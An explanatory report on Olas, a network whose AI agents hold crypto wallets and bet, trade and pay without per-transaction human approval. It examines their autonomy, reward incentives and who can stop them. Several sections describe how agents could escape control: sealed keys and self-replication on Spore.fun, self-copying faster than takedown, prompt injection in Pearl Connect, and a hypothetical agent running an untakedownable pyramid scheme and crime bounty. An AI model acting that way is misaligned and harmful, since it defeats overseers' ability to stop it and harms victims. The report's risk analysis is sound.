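# What Olas shows about AI agents that earn, trade and pay without human control

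## What Olas is and how its agents handle money

Olas is a cryptocurrency network whose users run AI agents that hold and spend money. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. On Olas, these actions include placing bets, paying other agents for information and collecting winnings, and no person approves each payment. The network's main business, a set of agents that bet on news events, started in mid-2023. The agents transact on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep and no single party can rewrite, so anyone can look up what they did. This makes Olas a useful test case for people who worry about AI agents with access to cryptocurrency and want to know how independent such agents are, who can stop them, who is responsible for them and how people could misuse them.

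### Origins and aims

David Minarsch came to crypto from economics and game theory. He spent two years at the company Fetch.ai, where his team built one of the first agent frameworks in crypto around wallets that machines control. In 2021, as he told crypto.news in *Pearl prediction markets and the long tail of AI liquidity*, he brought what he had learned to Valory, the company behind Olas. The network began the same year under the name Autonolas, as a DAO with about 50 founding members. A DAO is an organisation whose token holders vote on decisions, which smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) then carry out.

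Holders who lock up OLAS, the Olas token, get votes based on how much they lock and for how long, as Autonolas explained in the summary of its whitepaper. In an emergency such as a security hole, a few trusted members can use a shared wallet to change some parts of the system without a vote. People who run agents put down OLAS as a deposit to qualify for activity rewards.

Olas has a political argument for this approach. In Olas' *Co-own AI*, the project's account of its own history, the founders warn that labs like OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind hope to have their agents run everything soon, and that the best AI could end up "owned by the few and rented by the many". As an alternative, the whitepaper summary described groups of people owning and running an AI service together, but by November 2025, Olas' *Introducing Pearl v1* described an agent that belongs to a single user. This change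 followed a shift in Valory's business. Valory first sold agents to DAOs such as CowSwap and Balancer, but by Minarsch's account this never really took off, and the company turned to consumers in 2023, after ChatGPT.

Ownership is limited in either version. An Olas user owns the agent's wallet and runs open-source code, but Omenstrat, the network's oldest betting agent, relies on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026). Its forecasting ability therefore depends on a model that the user doesn't own and that comes from one of the labs Olas warns about.

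### Wallets, keys and the Safe

Money on a blockchain sits at an address. An ordinary address has a private key, a long secret number, and whoever has the key can sign a transaction to spend the money. A program can store a key as easily as a person can, and it doesn't need a bank's permission to use it.

A smart contract can have an address and hold money too, and it pays out only under the rules in its code. But smart contracts are bad at most of what an AI agent has to do. According to the Autonolas whitepaper, they cannot do heavy computation, run continuously or read data from outside their own blockchain. So in Olas, the agent runs on an ordinary computer, and its money stays in a Safe, a popular type of smart-contract wallet.

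A Safe has a list of owners, which are addresses whose keys can sign for it. It also has a threshold, the number of owners who must sign before it pays. If a Safe has four owners and a threshold of three, a thief who steals one key cannot spend its money.

In the whitepaper's design, several operators, meaning people or companies that run an agent's software, each run a copy of the same program. Each copy runs alongside a node of Tendermint, consensus software that keeps the copies in agreement even if some crash or their operators cheat. Suppose four copies must decide on a payment that depends on the price of bitcoin. Each one looks up the price and shares its reading with the others, and all four then compute the same estimate from the pooled readings. If the estimate means a payment is due, the copies sign the payment and one of them submits it to the Safe, which counts the signatures.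 Tendermint tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the copies, so one dishonest operator out of four couldn't take the money. The copies themselves hold only small amounts for transaction fees.

Autonolas wanted this because DAOs were already using bots for jobs that smart contracts could not do, and everybody had to trust whoever ran the bots.

Most users today get something much simpler. Olas supports both arrangements and calls them "sovereign" agents (one operator, on a machine that the operator controls) and "decentralized" agents (several operators). The standard installation guide, Valory's *OLAS AI agents*, sets up the sovereign kind, with four accounts:

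- a master key, which belongs to the user and pays transaction fees
- a Master Safe for the user's funds, which the master key controls, along with a backup wallet if the user adds one
- an agent key, which the program uses to sign
- an agent Safe, whose only owner is the agent key

The guide covers both the agents that bet and the agents that sell predictions. Valory's separate instructions for the agents that create markets also specify one copy and a threshold of one. The older guide for betting agents, which dagacha has preserved in *trader-quickstart*, produces the same sole-owner Safe. Some services with several operators may well be running, since installation guides don't show how every service is set up. But anyone who follows the normal installation instructions ends up with one program, one key and a Safe that pays on a single signature.

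For someone betting their own money this is less of a retreat than it sounds. The one operator whom everybody has to trust is also the person who stands to lose. What does disappear is the second opinion. In the multi-operator design a faulty copy has to get past the others, while a Safe with one owner will pay whatever that owner signs. Olas points out that developers and users can set budget limits through the Safe. The bet limits that Valory documents for Omenstrat sit somewhere else, in the settings of the agent's own program, and there they bind only as long as the program runs as written. A thief with the agent key could ignore them. (So could the user, who has a copy of that key in a folder on the same computer.)

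### One bet from start to finish

Olas Predict is the collection of agents that bet on news events. The idea came out of a 2023 meeting between Minarsch and a co-founder of Gnosis, the group behind the Gnosis Chain blockchain. In *The Prediction Agent Economy*, one of Minarsch's co-founders says the two men thought the cost of human participation had held prediction markets back and that agents could do the work instead.

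A prediction market sells shares in the answer to a question. A Yes share pays 1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.60 works as a forecast of about 60%. The Olas agents began on Omen, a prediction market on Gnosis Chain that uses xDAI, a currency worth about a dollar. Olas divides the work among four kinds of agent: market creators, traders, prediction brokers (also called Mechs) and closers. The amounts below are invented examples, except those taken from Valory's settings.

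In the workflow of Valory's *Market creator*, as it stood in March 2025, the creator agent collects recent headlines and has a language model turn them into questions, five at a time. A question might be whether a central bank will cut interest rates by Friday. People then approve or reject the questions on a server, which is the only step in the whole process where Valory's guides call for a human decision about a particular market. The agent picks an approved question at random, opens a market for it on Omen and puts in money. If it puts in 10 xDAI (Valory's default is one cent), the pool starts with 10 Yes shares and 10 No shares, each priced at 0.50.

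Next, a trader agent finds the market. Its owner put money in its Safe and started the program earlier, and doesn't need to do anything now. Under the default settings in Valory's *omenstrat-quickstart*, the trader looks only at markets from a single creator address. It scores prediction tools on their past accuracy and picks the one with the best score about nine times in ten. The rest of the time it picks at random, to find out whether another tool has become better. It pays a prediction broker, say, 0.01 xDAI and sends the question in a fixed template, requesting the probabilities of yes and no.

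The broker runs the question and some current news through a language model and sends back 0.70 for yes. Nobody checks the answer. The person who runs the broker does nothing except set up its access to AI models beforehand.

By default, the trader stakes a fixed amount, here 1 xDAI. The market takes a 2% fee of 0.02 xDAI and turns the other 0.98 into 0.98 Yes shares and 0.98 No shares. To bet on Yes, the trader swaps its No shares for more Yes shares from the pool. Omen's pricing rule keeps the number of Yes shares in the pool times the number of No shares constant, at 10 × 10 = 100. The swap raises the pool's No shares to 10.98, so its Yes shares must fall to 100 / 10.98 = 9.11, and the trader receives the other 0.89. It now has 1.87 Yes shares, and the price of Yes has risen from 0.50 to about 0.55. If the bank does cut rates, the trader makes 0.86 xDAI after subtracting the stake and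 what it paid for the prediction. The program skips any bet with a potential profit below 0.1 xDAI, so this bet goes ahead.

Owners can switch from fixed stakes to the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to bet so that the money grows as fast as possible over many bets. In its simplest form, the share is (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*), where *q* is the believed probability and *p* is the price. Here, the share is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 40%. For a trader with 10 xDAI in its Safe, that would be a bet of 4 xDAI, but Valory's sample settings cap each bet at 2.

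After Friday, the network whose agents opened the market and traded in it also supplies an agent to post the result. Omen settles results through Reality.eth, where anyone can post an answer with a deposit, and anyone who disagrees can post a different answer with twice the deposit. An answer becomes final if nobody challenges it for a set time, one day by default. The closer agent in Valory's *Market Resolver* (2026) pays a prediction broker to find out what happened, then posts the answer with 0.01 xDAI. If a challenger deposits 0.02, the agent reposts its answer with 0.04 without asking the broker again. If the challenger then deposits 0.08, the agent gives up, because its next deposit would exceed its cap of 0.04. Once the answer is final, the trader collects 1.87 xDAI into its Safe, again with no person involved.

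In this chain, language models draft the question, estimate the probability and look up the result. Ordinary code with fixed rules handles everything that moves money, including choosing the tool, sizing the bet, making the purchase and placing deposits on the answer. *The Prediction Agent Economy* describes creators and traders as having no direct access to intelligence, which they buy from the brokers. If a language model is badly wrong about interest rates, the trader can lose its stake, but the model can't send the trader's money to a stranger because the trader takes only two numbers from it.

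### Omenstrat, Polystrat and Pearl Connect

Most people now encounter Olas through Pearl, a desktop app that Olas calls an "AI agent app store". VentureBeat's *Olas launches first ever AI agent store with $13.8M backing* reports that a $13.8 million round led by the investment firm 1kx funded the launch. A test version of Pearl appeared in early 2024 and the first full version in November 2025. According to Olas, users can sign in with a Google or Apple account, deposit money with a debit card and press a button to start an agent, which runs on their own device. The app creates the Safes in the background. Three of Olas's products for prediction markets are easy to confuse, but they differ in how much they do without the user.

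Omenstrat is the trader from the example above. It has run on Omen since 2023 and was called Prediction Trader until January 2026. Olas promises on its *Omenstrat* product page that the agent will find markets, buy predictions, place trades and collect winnings without manual input, which matches what the code does.

Polystrat has done the same kind of work since February 2026 on Polymarket, a far larger market. Olas agents neither write nor settle the questions there, and Minarsch describes Polystrat as "just like a user of Polymarket". Fixed rules first filter the markets by features such as how easy they are to trade in and how soon they close, usually within four or five days. Prediction tools built on AI models then supply the probabilities, and a pricing program on the user's computer turns those into positions. The user funds the agent and either describes a strategy in plain language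 or keeps the default, which Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026) labels "risky". The agent then trades around the clock. A language model presumably translates the plain-language strategy into settings, which would give the model somewhat more influence than in the basic Omenstrat set-up.

Pearl Connect gives a Safe to a general-purpose coding agent, either Claude Code or Claude Desktop from Anthropic, which uses it when the user tells it to. Lagonsin (2026), in *Olas launches Pearl Connect for Claude coding agents*, reported that a beta version launched that August on two blockchains, Gnosis and Polygon. A user can ask Claude to research a market on Polymarket or Omen, buy a probability estimate from a prediction broker and prepare the trade. Pearl Connect does not trade on its own, and Olas presents it as a co-pilot.

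Pearl Connect is the product with the most human direction, but it also gives a language model the most direct control over money. In Omenstrat the model fills in two numbers, while in Pearl Connect it writes the transaction, which can involve any compatible smart contract that the user names. Pearl signs on the user's machine and keeps the private keys outside the AI session, so the model should never see them. But Olas concedes that nobody can fully rule out prompt injection, where text on a web page or in a file tricks the model into treating it as an instruction, and that this could lead to actions the user never intended. The company advises people to switch off automatic running for their other Pearl agents while Connect is active. Users also direct the agent without necessarily approving each step. Lagonsin notes that if a transaction fails, the coding agent can either notify the user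 or try again.

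## How independent the agents are

When people call an AI agent autonomous, they may mean that it acts without approval, that it covers its own costs, or that it would keep running if its sponsor left. An agent can do one of these without the others. For example, a program can place bets without approval and still need somebody to add money to its wallet. Omenstrat and Polystrat act without approval once a user has funded and started them. The evidence that they cover their own costs is weak, and neither could last long without the people who run and maintain it.

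### Four levels of self-sovereignty

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a scale for this. By a self-sovereign agent they mean an AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, with no continuing human involvement. They describe four levels:

- Level 1: the agent uses tools and carries out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment.
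- Level 2: the agent controls money, buys what it needs and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on one host, so whoever shuts down that machine or account stops it, however rich it is.
- Level 3: the agent can rent new machines and copy itself onto them, keys and memory included, faster than anyone can take the copies down.
- Level 4: the agent also changes its own strategies, tools and code, tests the changes and keeps working as conditions shift.

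The threshold for Level 2 is a break-even condition, E[*R*] ≥ *C*, where E[*R*] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a month, and *C* is what it costs to run over the same period. The costs are the AI model, outside tools, computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. For an agent that bets, *R* has to mean winnings minus stakes. Otherwise an agent that bet 100 and got 90 back would seem to have earned 90.

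An Omenstrat agent meets part of Level 2's requirements. Its key alone controls its Safe, and it buys its own predictions and places bets without the user's approval. But the user supplies the computer, the electricity and the starting money. Under Olas' *Agent Integration Checklist*, which developers follow to get an agent into Pearl, Pearl checks the agent's balance every few minutes and, if it has dropped below a threshold, asks the user to approve a transfer from the Master Safe.

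The agents are much further from Levels 3 and 4, partly by design. Olas' *Polystrat or OpenClaw* (2026) advertises Polystrat as safer than a general-purpose agent because it can do only what its developers programmed. It can't browse the web, open files or install code, so it also has no way to rent a server and copy itself there. Valory's staff improve its strategies, using data on how the agents have traded. The closest Omenstrat gets to self-improvement is favouring the prediction tool with the best record.

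Both are therefore Level 1 agents with a Level 2 wallet. Steady profits could move them to a higher level if they also covered the cost of the computer.

An Omenstrat agent whose owner forgot about it would keep betting until its money ran out or its computer stopped. Even a profitable agent would need other people to open markets, run the brokers, maintain the AI models and update the software. In early 2026, according to Olas' *Q1 2026* (2026), the network retired the prediction brokers that had served traders since 2023 and pointed users to a newer marketplace. An agent that still relied on the old brokers and had nobody to update it would presumably have had nowhere to buy predictions.

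### Three years of activity

Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026) reports 362 active Omenstrat agents on 14 June 2026 and an average of 375 a day over the previous 30 days. They had made 14.3 million transactions since July 2023, about 521,000 of them in those 30 days. That works out to about 46 transactions per agent per day.

Few people would make 46 transactions by hand every day on markets about minor news events, so this is decent evidence that software is making them. The number of bets is lower, because Olas counts placing a bet, paying a broker and collecting winnings as separate transactions, and a single bet can involve all three.

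An agent also needs to do little to count as "active". Olas' *Data verification*, which explains how the network calculates its statistics, counts any agent wallet with at least one on-chain interaction that day. Since early 2026, Pearl users have been able to run as many agents as they like, each with its own wallet and deposit, so 375 agents could belong to far fewer than 375 people.

The population hasn't grown much. Reports from February 2025 put it at nearly 500 agents a day, although that figure may include Olas agents of other kinds. A closer comparison comes from a case study of the prediction agents that Olas (2024) published with Gnosis:

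| | November 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents per day | more than 300 | 375 |
| Transactions per month | more than 340,000 | about 521,000 |
| Prediction accuracy | 79% | 68% |

Transactions have grown faster than the number of agents, from very roughly 38 per agent per day to 46. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the questions may have become harder and Olas may have calculated the earlier figure differently, having tracked accuracy daily only since late 2025.

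### Accuracy and profit

An accuracy of 68% could mean a profit or a loss, depending on the prices the agents paid. If an agent with that accuracy buys one share in each of 100 markets at an average price of 0.70, and each share pays 1 if the agent is right, it spends 70 and collects 68, a loss of 0.02 a share. Omen's 2% fee raises the cost of each share to about 0.714 and the loss to 0.034, and the agent still has to pay the broker. At an average price of 0.60, the same agent would make 0.08 a share before fees.

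So for equal purchases, the accuracy an agent needs to break even is the average price it pays. An agent can reach high accuracy without skill by buying favourites. Accrue's *PolyPocket* is a data page on one Polymarket wallet with no known link to Olas. The wallet won 90.6% of its 4,000 trades but lost about $4,400, because it bought mostly shares that already cost more than 80 cents. Another wallet, which appears in Accrue's *olas-atatakai*, won 66.3% of 107 trades, close to Omenstrat's win rate, but lost 3.1%, or about $6. Only the name suggests that it is an Olas agent, and 107 trades are too few to prove much.

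Olas could answer the question with its "partial ROI", the return from prediction markets alone after stakes, transaction fees and payments to brokers. Its "final ROI" adds activity rewards, converted from OLAS to dollars. Neither includes the cost of the user's computer or electricity, so even a positive final ROI wouldn't quite meet the break-even condition. The headline figure on Olas' page for the prediction economy is an average total ROI, which includes the rewards.

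The returns Olas has promoted are for selected agents. Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025) singled out agent 2268, which had made 85% that month, and a month later Olas wrote of notable results for some agents "in certain instances". Digital Today, relaying a CoinDesk report from March 2026, gave a return of 376% for Polystrat, but on a single trade. By early April, Polystrat agents had made nearly 14,700 trades in 1,750 markets. With that many trades, there would be a few large wins even if the average trade lost money. Neither Polystrat nor Omenstrat seems to have a published average that separates trading profit from rewards, though the database queries needed to calculate one for Omenstrat are public.

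There is also reason to doubt that Omenstrat agents could all profit from trading, because a prediction market pays out only what people and agents have put into it. If Omenstrat agents bet mainly against each other, one agent's gain is another's loss, so as a group they can profit only by taking money from the market creator's pool or from outside bettors. Olas agents create and fund many of these markets, so some of that money would come from within the same network. Polystrat has better prospects because outsiders bet a lot of money on Polymarket, though many of them are skilled.

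### What the activity rewards pay for

*The Prediction Agent Economy* gives two reasons why people run traders: the chance of a profit and the staking incentives, which are the OLAS activity rewards. Moscatiello, Minarsch and colleagues explain in *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent* how a trader earns these rewards.

The owner registers the trading agent, deposits OLAS and transfers the agent's registry token to a staking contract. A counter on the blockchain records the agent's requests to prediction brokers. Periodically, the agent's software prompts the staking contract to check whether the count has gone up by the required number. If it has, the agent earns a reward, regardless of whether its predictions were right or its bets made money.

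The rewards come largely from newly created OLAS. Token holders vote on how to divide it among staking contracts, and the DAO caps the total and the amount each agent can receive. OLAS holders therefore bear the cost, because each new token reduces their share of the supply. When a contract runs out of funds, its agents stop earning. Moscatiello and colleagues expected that profits from DAO-owned agents would replace the new tokens over time. Olas could also offset the new tokens by using a protocol fee to buy and destroy OLAS, but the network lists that fee at 0%.

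The rewards can cover an agent's losses. Suppose a trader makes 200 bets of 1 xDAI in a month, loses 3% on average and pays 0.01 xDAI for each prediction. It loses 6 xDAI on the bets and spends 2 xDAI on predictions, for a total loss of 8 xDAI. If it also earns OLAS worth 10 xDAI, it finishes the month 2 xDAI ahead. Its partial ROI is about −4% and its final ROI about +1%. The owner has a good reason to keep the agent running, even though it loses money on its bets. If the price of OLAS then halves, the same agent loses 3 xDAI a month and the owner may well switch it off.

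An agent like this has two sponsors, its owner and the holders of OLAS. Qu and colleagues write that most other crypto agents with their own wallets rely on issuing a joke cryptocurrency, or memecoin, for income. Olas agents improve on this by selling and using a real service, but to the extent that rewards keep them running, they also depend on the issue of a token.

The rewards also encourage transactions for their own sake. A trader that is a few requests short of its target has a reason to buy predictions it doesn't need. In January 2026 Olas counted 13 million transactions in its prediction economy. Of these, 10 million were between agents, a category that covers traffic on its marketplace for prediction brokers. So roughly three quarters of the activity was the kind the rewards encourage. Some of it is surely useful, since a sensible trader looks at several markets before it finds a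 bet worth making, but nobody has separated the useful requests from the unnecessary ones.

Olas was open about wanting the activity. Moscatiello and colleagues suggest that other blockchains could pay such rewards to gain agents as daily users. The 2024 case study presents the agents' share of Safe transactions on Gnosis Chain, more than 35%, as a success for the project. Some of the transactions happen because of the rewards, so the transaction count is a poor measure of demand.

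### What on-chain counts can prove

Researchers tested similar counts elsewhere in crypto in 2026 and found that they substantially overstated real activity. The closest parallel to Olas is x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as part of its request, usually in USDC, a digital dollar. Companies called facilitators pass the payments to the blockchain and cover the fees. Olas added support for x402 in late 2025.

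*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers x402 payments on the Base blockchain over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. It counts USDC transfers that carried a certain type of authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators. There were 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each on average.

To work out which payments were real, they then traced where each wallet got its money and where the money went next, and checked whether it ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. The usual signs of fake trading, such as identical amounts and machine-like timing, are little help when honest customers are machines too. In 21.20% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 63.78% stayed within a group of linked wallets, such as those with the same original funder.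 Some of these could be a legitimate company's internal bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of independent customers. Only 15.02% fell outside both categories.

The value of genuine trade was between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Anyone could have reproduced the whole transaction count for about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would have paid.

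Ling and colleagues did not cover Gnosis Chain, where Omenstrat trades, and Omenstrat's owners pay their own transaction fees, so padding the numbers there costs them money. But the main conclusion, that a payment count can measure the incentive to transact instead of real adoption, applies wherever activity earns rewards. The same kind of tracing on Olas would show how many traders share a funder and whether any of them pay brokers that belong to the same person. There is currently no evidence of large-scale self-dealing on Olas, but the transaction count can't rule it out.

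Counts of registered agents are even weaker evidence. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain, with an identity and reviews from clients. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May, and downloaded the files that the registrations pointed to. Of more than 170,000 registrations, only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one live service. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions had created nearly half of the listed agents. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, showed signs of being coordinated fakes.

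Olas has also listed agents under ERC-8004, but on Gnosis and Polygon, which Xiong and colleagues did not study. One of them, the Omenstrat trader in QuickNode's *Agent #2586*, had five pieces of feedback, all from one client. Olas's own count of active agents is at least stricter than a count of registrations, because an agent must make a transaction to be counted.

A later study, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives a more encouraging figure for some registered agents. It found 386,665 ERC-8004 identities across 26 blockchains in August. Of 605 sampled wallets linked to identities that advertised a service through MCP, a standard way for AI models to use outside tools, 445 had sent at least one successful transaction that year. The study also counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. Programs that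 buy data by the request would be expected to make tiny payments, but these are also the cheapest kind to fake, and the study did not trace who was behind them.

None of these counts can show whether an AI made the decisions. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied this question in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* for DeFi investment agents, which trade or manage money through smart contracts instead of banks and brokers. They started with more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label, narrowed these to 1,035 that offered trading or investment, and examined ten closely. They chose the ten, which did not include Olas, for size and variety, so the results don't represent the whole market.

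Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled funds. Two put money into passive strategies, and five gave advice or ran simulations. Four had public wallet addresses, but even for these, Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether software had started a trade or a person had signed it, because the ledger records a wallet's transactions but not who or what made them.

Yu and colleagues also traced the funds of 11 agent treasuries on the Solana blockchain. The treasuries still had more than $30 million in paper gains, while the 925,323 holders of the associated tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million. An agent's treasury can show a gain while the people who financed it lose money, which is relevant to Olas because OLAS holders pay for activity rewards.

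The evidence for autonomy is stronger for Omenstrat than for most of those ten projects. Its code is public, the standard set-up needs no human signature, and hundreds of wallets trade at a pace that would exhaust a person. But public code doesn't prove which version a given user runs, and the user has a copy of the agent's key. Steady trading could also come from a simple script that buys an AI forecast to earn its reward and then bets on the favourite, rather than from an agent that uses the forecasts it pays for.

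### Whether agents can now earn a living

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought that agents still struggled to earn money reliably. Part of their evidence was the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. They cited a 2025 figure of 2.5%, but noted that language models were improving rapidly.

Even a much higher score wouldn't show that agents can do such work at a profit, because an agent also has to find clients, get paid and cover the cost of running a top model at high effort. Qu and colleagues had already complained that no comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and cost together. But they also point out that an agent can support itself with one profitable niche, without being good at everything.

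Better models may help freelancers more than bettors, because a client who buys a design brings in new money, while a bettor has to win money from other bettors, who can use the same model. An Omenstrat agent can't switch to freelance work, because its program only trades in prediction markets. A general-purpose agent with a wallet, such as Claude in Pearl Connect, could try freelance work if its user told it to.

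## Who can stop an agent and who answers for it

A user can stop an Omenstrat agent's program by shutting down the laptop it runs on, but the agent's open bets stay in the market and its money stays in the Safe, where anyone with the agent key can still spend it. Halting the software, freezing the money and undoing a trade require separate powers, and on Olas different people can hold them.

### Halting the software and freezing the money

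The table below covers an agent with a single operator. The registry owner is the person or group whose wallet controls the agent's entry in Olas's on-chain registry.

| | Power over the program | Power over the money |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | can switch it off | can move it with the agent key |
| Registry owner | can end its registration | can reclaim the Safe in some set-ups |
| Holder of the backup wallet | none directly | controls the Master Safe, but not the agent Safe |
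| AI model provider | can cut off forecasts | none |
| Trading platform | can refuse its orders, if a company handles them | none over money in the Safe |
| Stablecoin issuer | none | can freeze its own coins |
| DAO | can end activity rewards | none |

In the standard installation, one user fills the first three roles. The differences between the roles matter when that user loses the laptop, or when a group owns an agent that somebody else runs.

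Olas' *Manage the life cycle of a service* lists five states for a registry entry. In Pre-Registration, the owner can still change the entry. In Active Registration, operators register the copies of the program they will run. When they fill every slot, the entry moves to Finished Registration. The owner then creates the Safe, which moves the entry to Deployed, and operators can start their copies. The owner can terminate a deployed agent with one transaction, which moves the entry to Terminated Bonded. Unbonding the copies then ends their registration and returns the entry to Pre-Registration.

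Terminating an Olas agent changes only its registry entry, although Olas' *Threat model* describes the owner as someone who sets the agent up "and can shut it down". Termination doesn't reach the operator's computer, and the life-cycle guide includes no guarantee that the program will halt. According to Olas' *autonomy service*, a guide to the command-line tools, the agent's copies should transfer the Safe to the owner after termination. They can do this only if they are still running and detect the change. A copy that has crashed, or whose operator has altered its code, may never make the transfer.

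Termination doesn't release the funds by itself. If the copies fail to transfer the Safe, the owner can reclaim it only after all the operators have unbonded, and only if whoever deployed the agent chose a Safe with a recovery module. Otherwise the money stays with whoever has the keys. If the agent is staked, the staking contract holds its registry token, so the user presumably has to withdraw the token first.

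Olas' *Pearl* advises users who forget their password to connect a backup wallet to Safe and recover their funds, but this works only for funds in the Master Safe.

The sample agent in the command-line guide has four copies and a threshold of three, meaning three copies must sign each payment. If each copy has a different operator, the agent can still pay when one operator switches off, but not when two do. In general, it takes *n* − *t* + 1 operators to block payments, where *n* is the number of copies and *t* is the threshold. Losing two copies would also stop the rest from reaching agreement, since Tendermint doesn't allow two failures out of four. Stealing the money would take three operators, because a payment needs three signatures.

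The same two operators could lock up everybody's funds by doing nothing. The owner could try the recovery module, but Olas's guides are unclear about who does the unbonding. One gives the job to the owner, while the other requires that all operators "have unbonded". If each operator has to unbond, a single refusal could block the recovery.

Outside companies have some leverage too. If OpenAI cut off a prediction broker's account, traders would lose that broker's forecasts, though they could switch to a broker that uses another model. Polymarket is a company that handles its users' orders, so it could turn an agent away. Omen runs on smart contracts, so closing its website wouldn't stop a program that trades with the contracts directly.

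Circle and Tether, which issue the dollar stablecoins USDC and USDT, freeze coins to enforce sanctions (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Omenstrat bets in xDAI, which derives from DAI, a stablecoin the same survey describes as decentralised, so there is no equivalent company to ask for a freeze.

The Olas DAO can cut off an agent's rewards, but it can't sign transactions from the agent's Safe. Autonolas included a timelock, a compulsory delay before a vote takes effect, so a vote would come too late to interrupt a bad trade. Staking contracts automatically evict agents that miss their activity targets for two periods in a row. An evicted agent loses its rewards but can presumably keep betting.

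### Undoing a trade

None of the parties in the table can reverse a completed trade. A bank can often recover a payment that went to the wrong person, but on a blockchain the recipient has to agree to send it back. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, mention Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and instead sent tokens worth $450,000.

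The people who maintain a blockchain can agree to override it, but they very rarely do. In 2016, stopping one rogue contract took a disputed split of the entire Ethereum network (Hu and Fangting, 2026, *Agent Inheritance Protocol*), and nobody would go that far to stop an Omenstrat bet.

The most important controls are therefore those that apply before the money leaves. Safe's *Human approval* shows developers how to give a wallet three owners, the agent and two people, and require two of them to sign each transaction. The agent can propose a payment but needs a person to sign it, and the two people can move the money without the agent. This would fix the main weakness of Olas's sole-owner Safe, but few Omenstrat users would want to approve dozens of transactions a day. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps and rate limits on the blockchain, along with circuit breakers that suspend an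 agent's permissions if its spending suddenly jumps. A cap in the Safe would limit how much a thief with the agent key could take at a time.

### Agents with sealed keys

Some developers want agents that they cannot control. They use a trusted execution environment, which *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) defines as an isolated region of a processor whose memory the computer's operating system can't read. An agent can create its key there, so even the person who launched it can't sign on its behalf.

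Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024, put this into practice. Each agent issued its own memecoin and paid for its computing with the proceeds. If the coins reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring. If they failed to reach it within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to destroy itself. By May 2025 there had been five generations, and only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

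Accounts conflict on who could stop these agents. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the developers had a "kill switch" and could terminate any agent at will. But *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) says that even the original developers cannot terminate the agents or get at their keys. The first account is more believable because it draws on interviews with the developers and four months of observation, while the second uses Spore.fun as a brief illustration of a theory. However, the developers may have removed the kill switch later. It is also possible to have a kill switch without access to the keys. The developers could then end the program but not open its wallet, and the money might be stuck there for good.

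The agents also depended on the social network X to promote their coins. X capped their posts at 2,400 a day and could suspend their accounts, and sealed keys did not protect them from that.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a compromise used for an agent called tee_hee_he. The credentials for its X account and wallet were sealed inside an Intel processor so that no developer could act as the agent during the run, but a timed release let people recover the credentials later.

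A standard Olas agent has no comparable protection from its owner, who has a copy of its key. Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" for the degree to which the systems beneath an agent resist intervention. The contracts that Omenstrat trades with are highly resistant, but the program itself, however clever it is, is as easy to stop as any other program on a laptop.

Hardness becomes a problem when the owner dies. Hu and Fangting observe that an agent on decentralised infrastructure stops only when it runs out of money, and that anyone who later tops up its wallet revives it. With an Olas agent on a home computer, the heirs would instead struggle to get the money out if they had neither the agent key nor a way to use the recovery module.

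### The case against giving agents cryptocurrency

Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency lets AI agents do harm in ways that access to ordinary money does not. They cite betting on prediction markets, with Olas as the source, among the existing uses. They start from four properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government stands between payer and recipient.
- Immutability: nobody can alter past transactions or, in most cases, a deployed smart contract.
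- Pseudonymity: accounts have addresses instead of names.
- Trustless transactions: contracts pay automatically, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

Marino and Juels identify three new routes to harm. In their main scenario, someone tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. With "autonomy", nobody can take the contract down, so it may keep collecting victims' money even after the agent has stopped. With "anonymity", investigators struggle to trace the contract to the agent or to find out how many others are running similar schemes. With "automaticity", the agent uses its proceeds to fund a second contract that offers a reward for a crime. The contract guarantees payment, so a criminal can accept the offer without trusting the agent or even knowing that it is an AI.

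Olas agents meet some of these conditions. Their bets are irreversible and need no bank's approval, and the agents pay brokers whose identity they don't know. But Omenstrat's program only trades in prediction markets, so it can't start a pyramid scheme. Claude in Pearl Connect comes closer because it writes its own transactions, though it works at the user's direction. Marino and Juels also worry that observers won't be able to tell agents from people on a blockchain, but Olas agents are easier to identify because Olas keeps a public registry of them.

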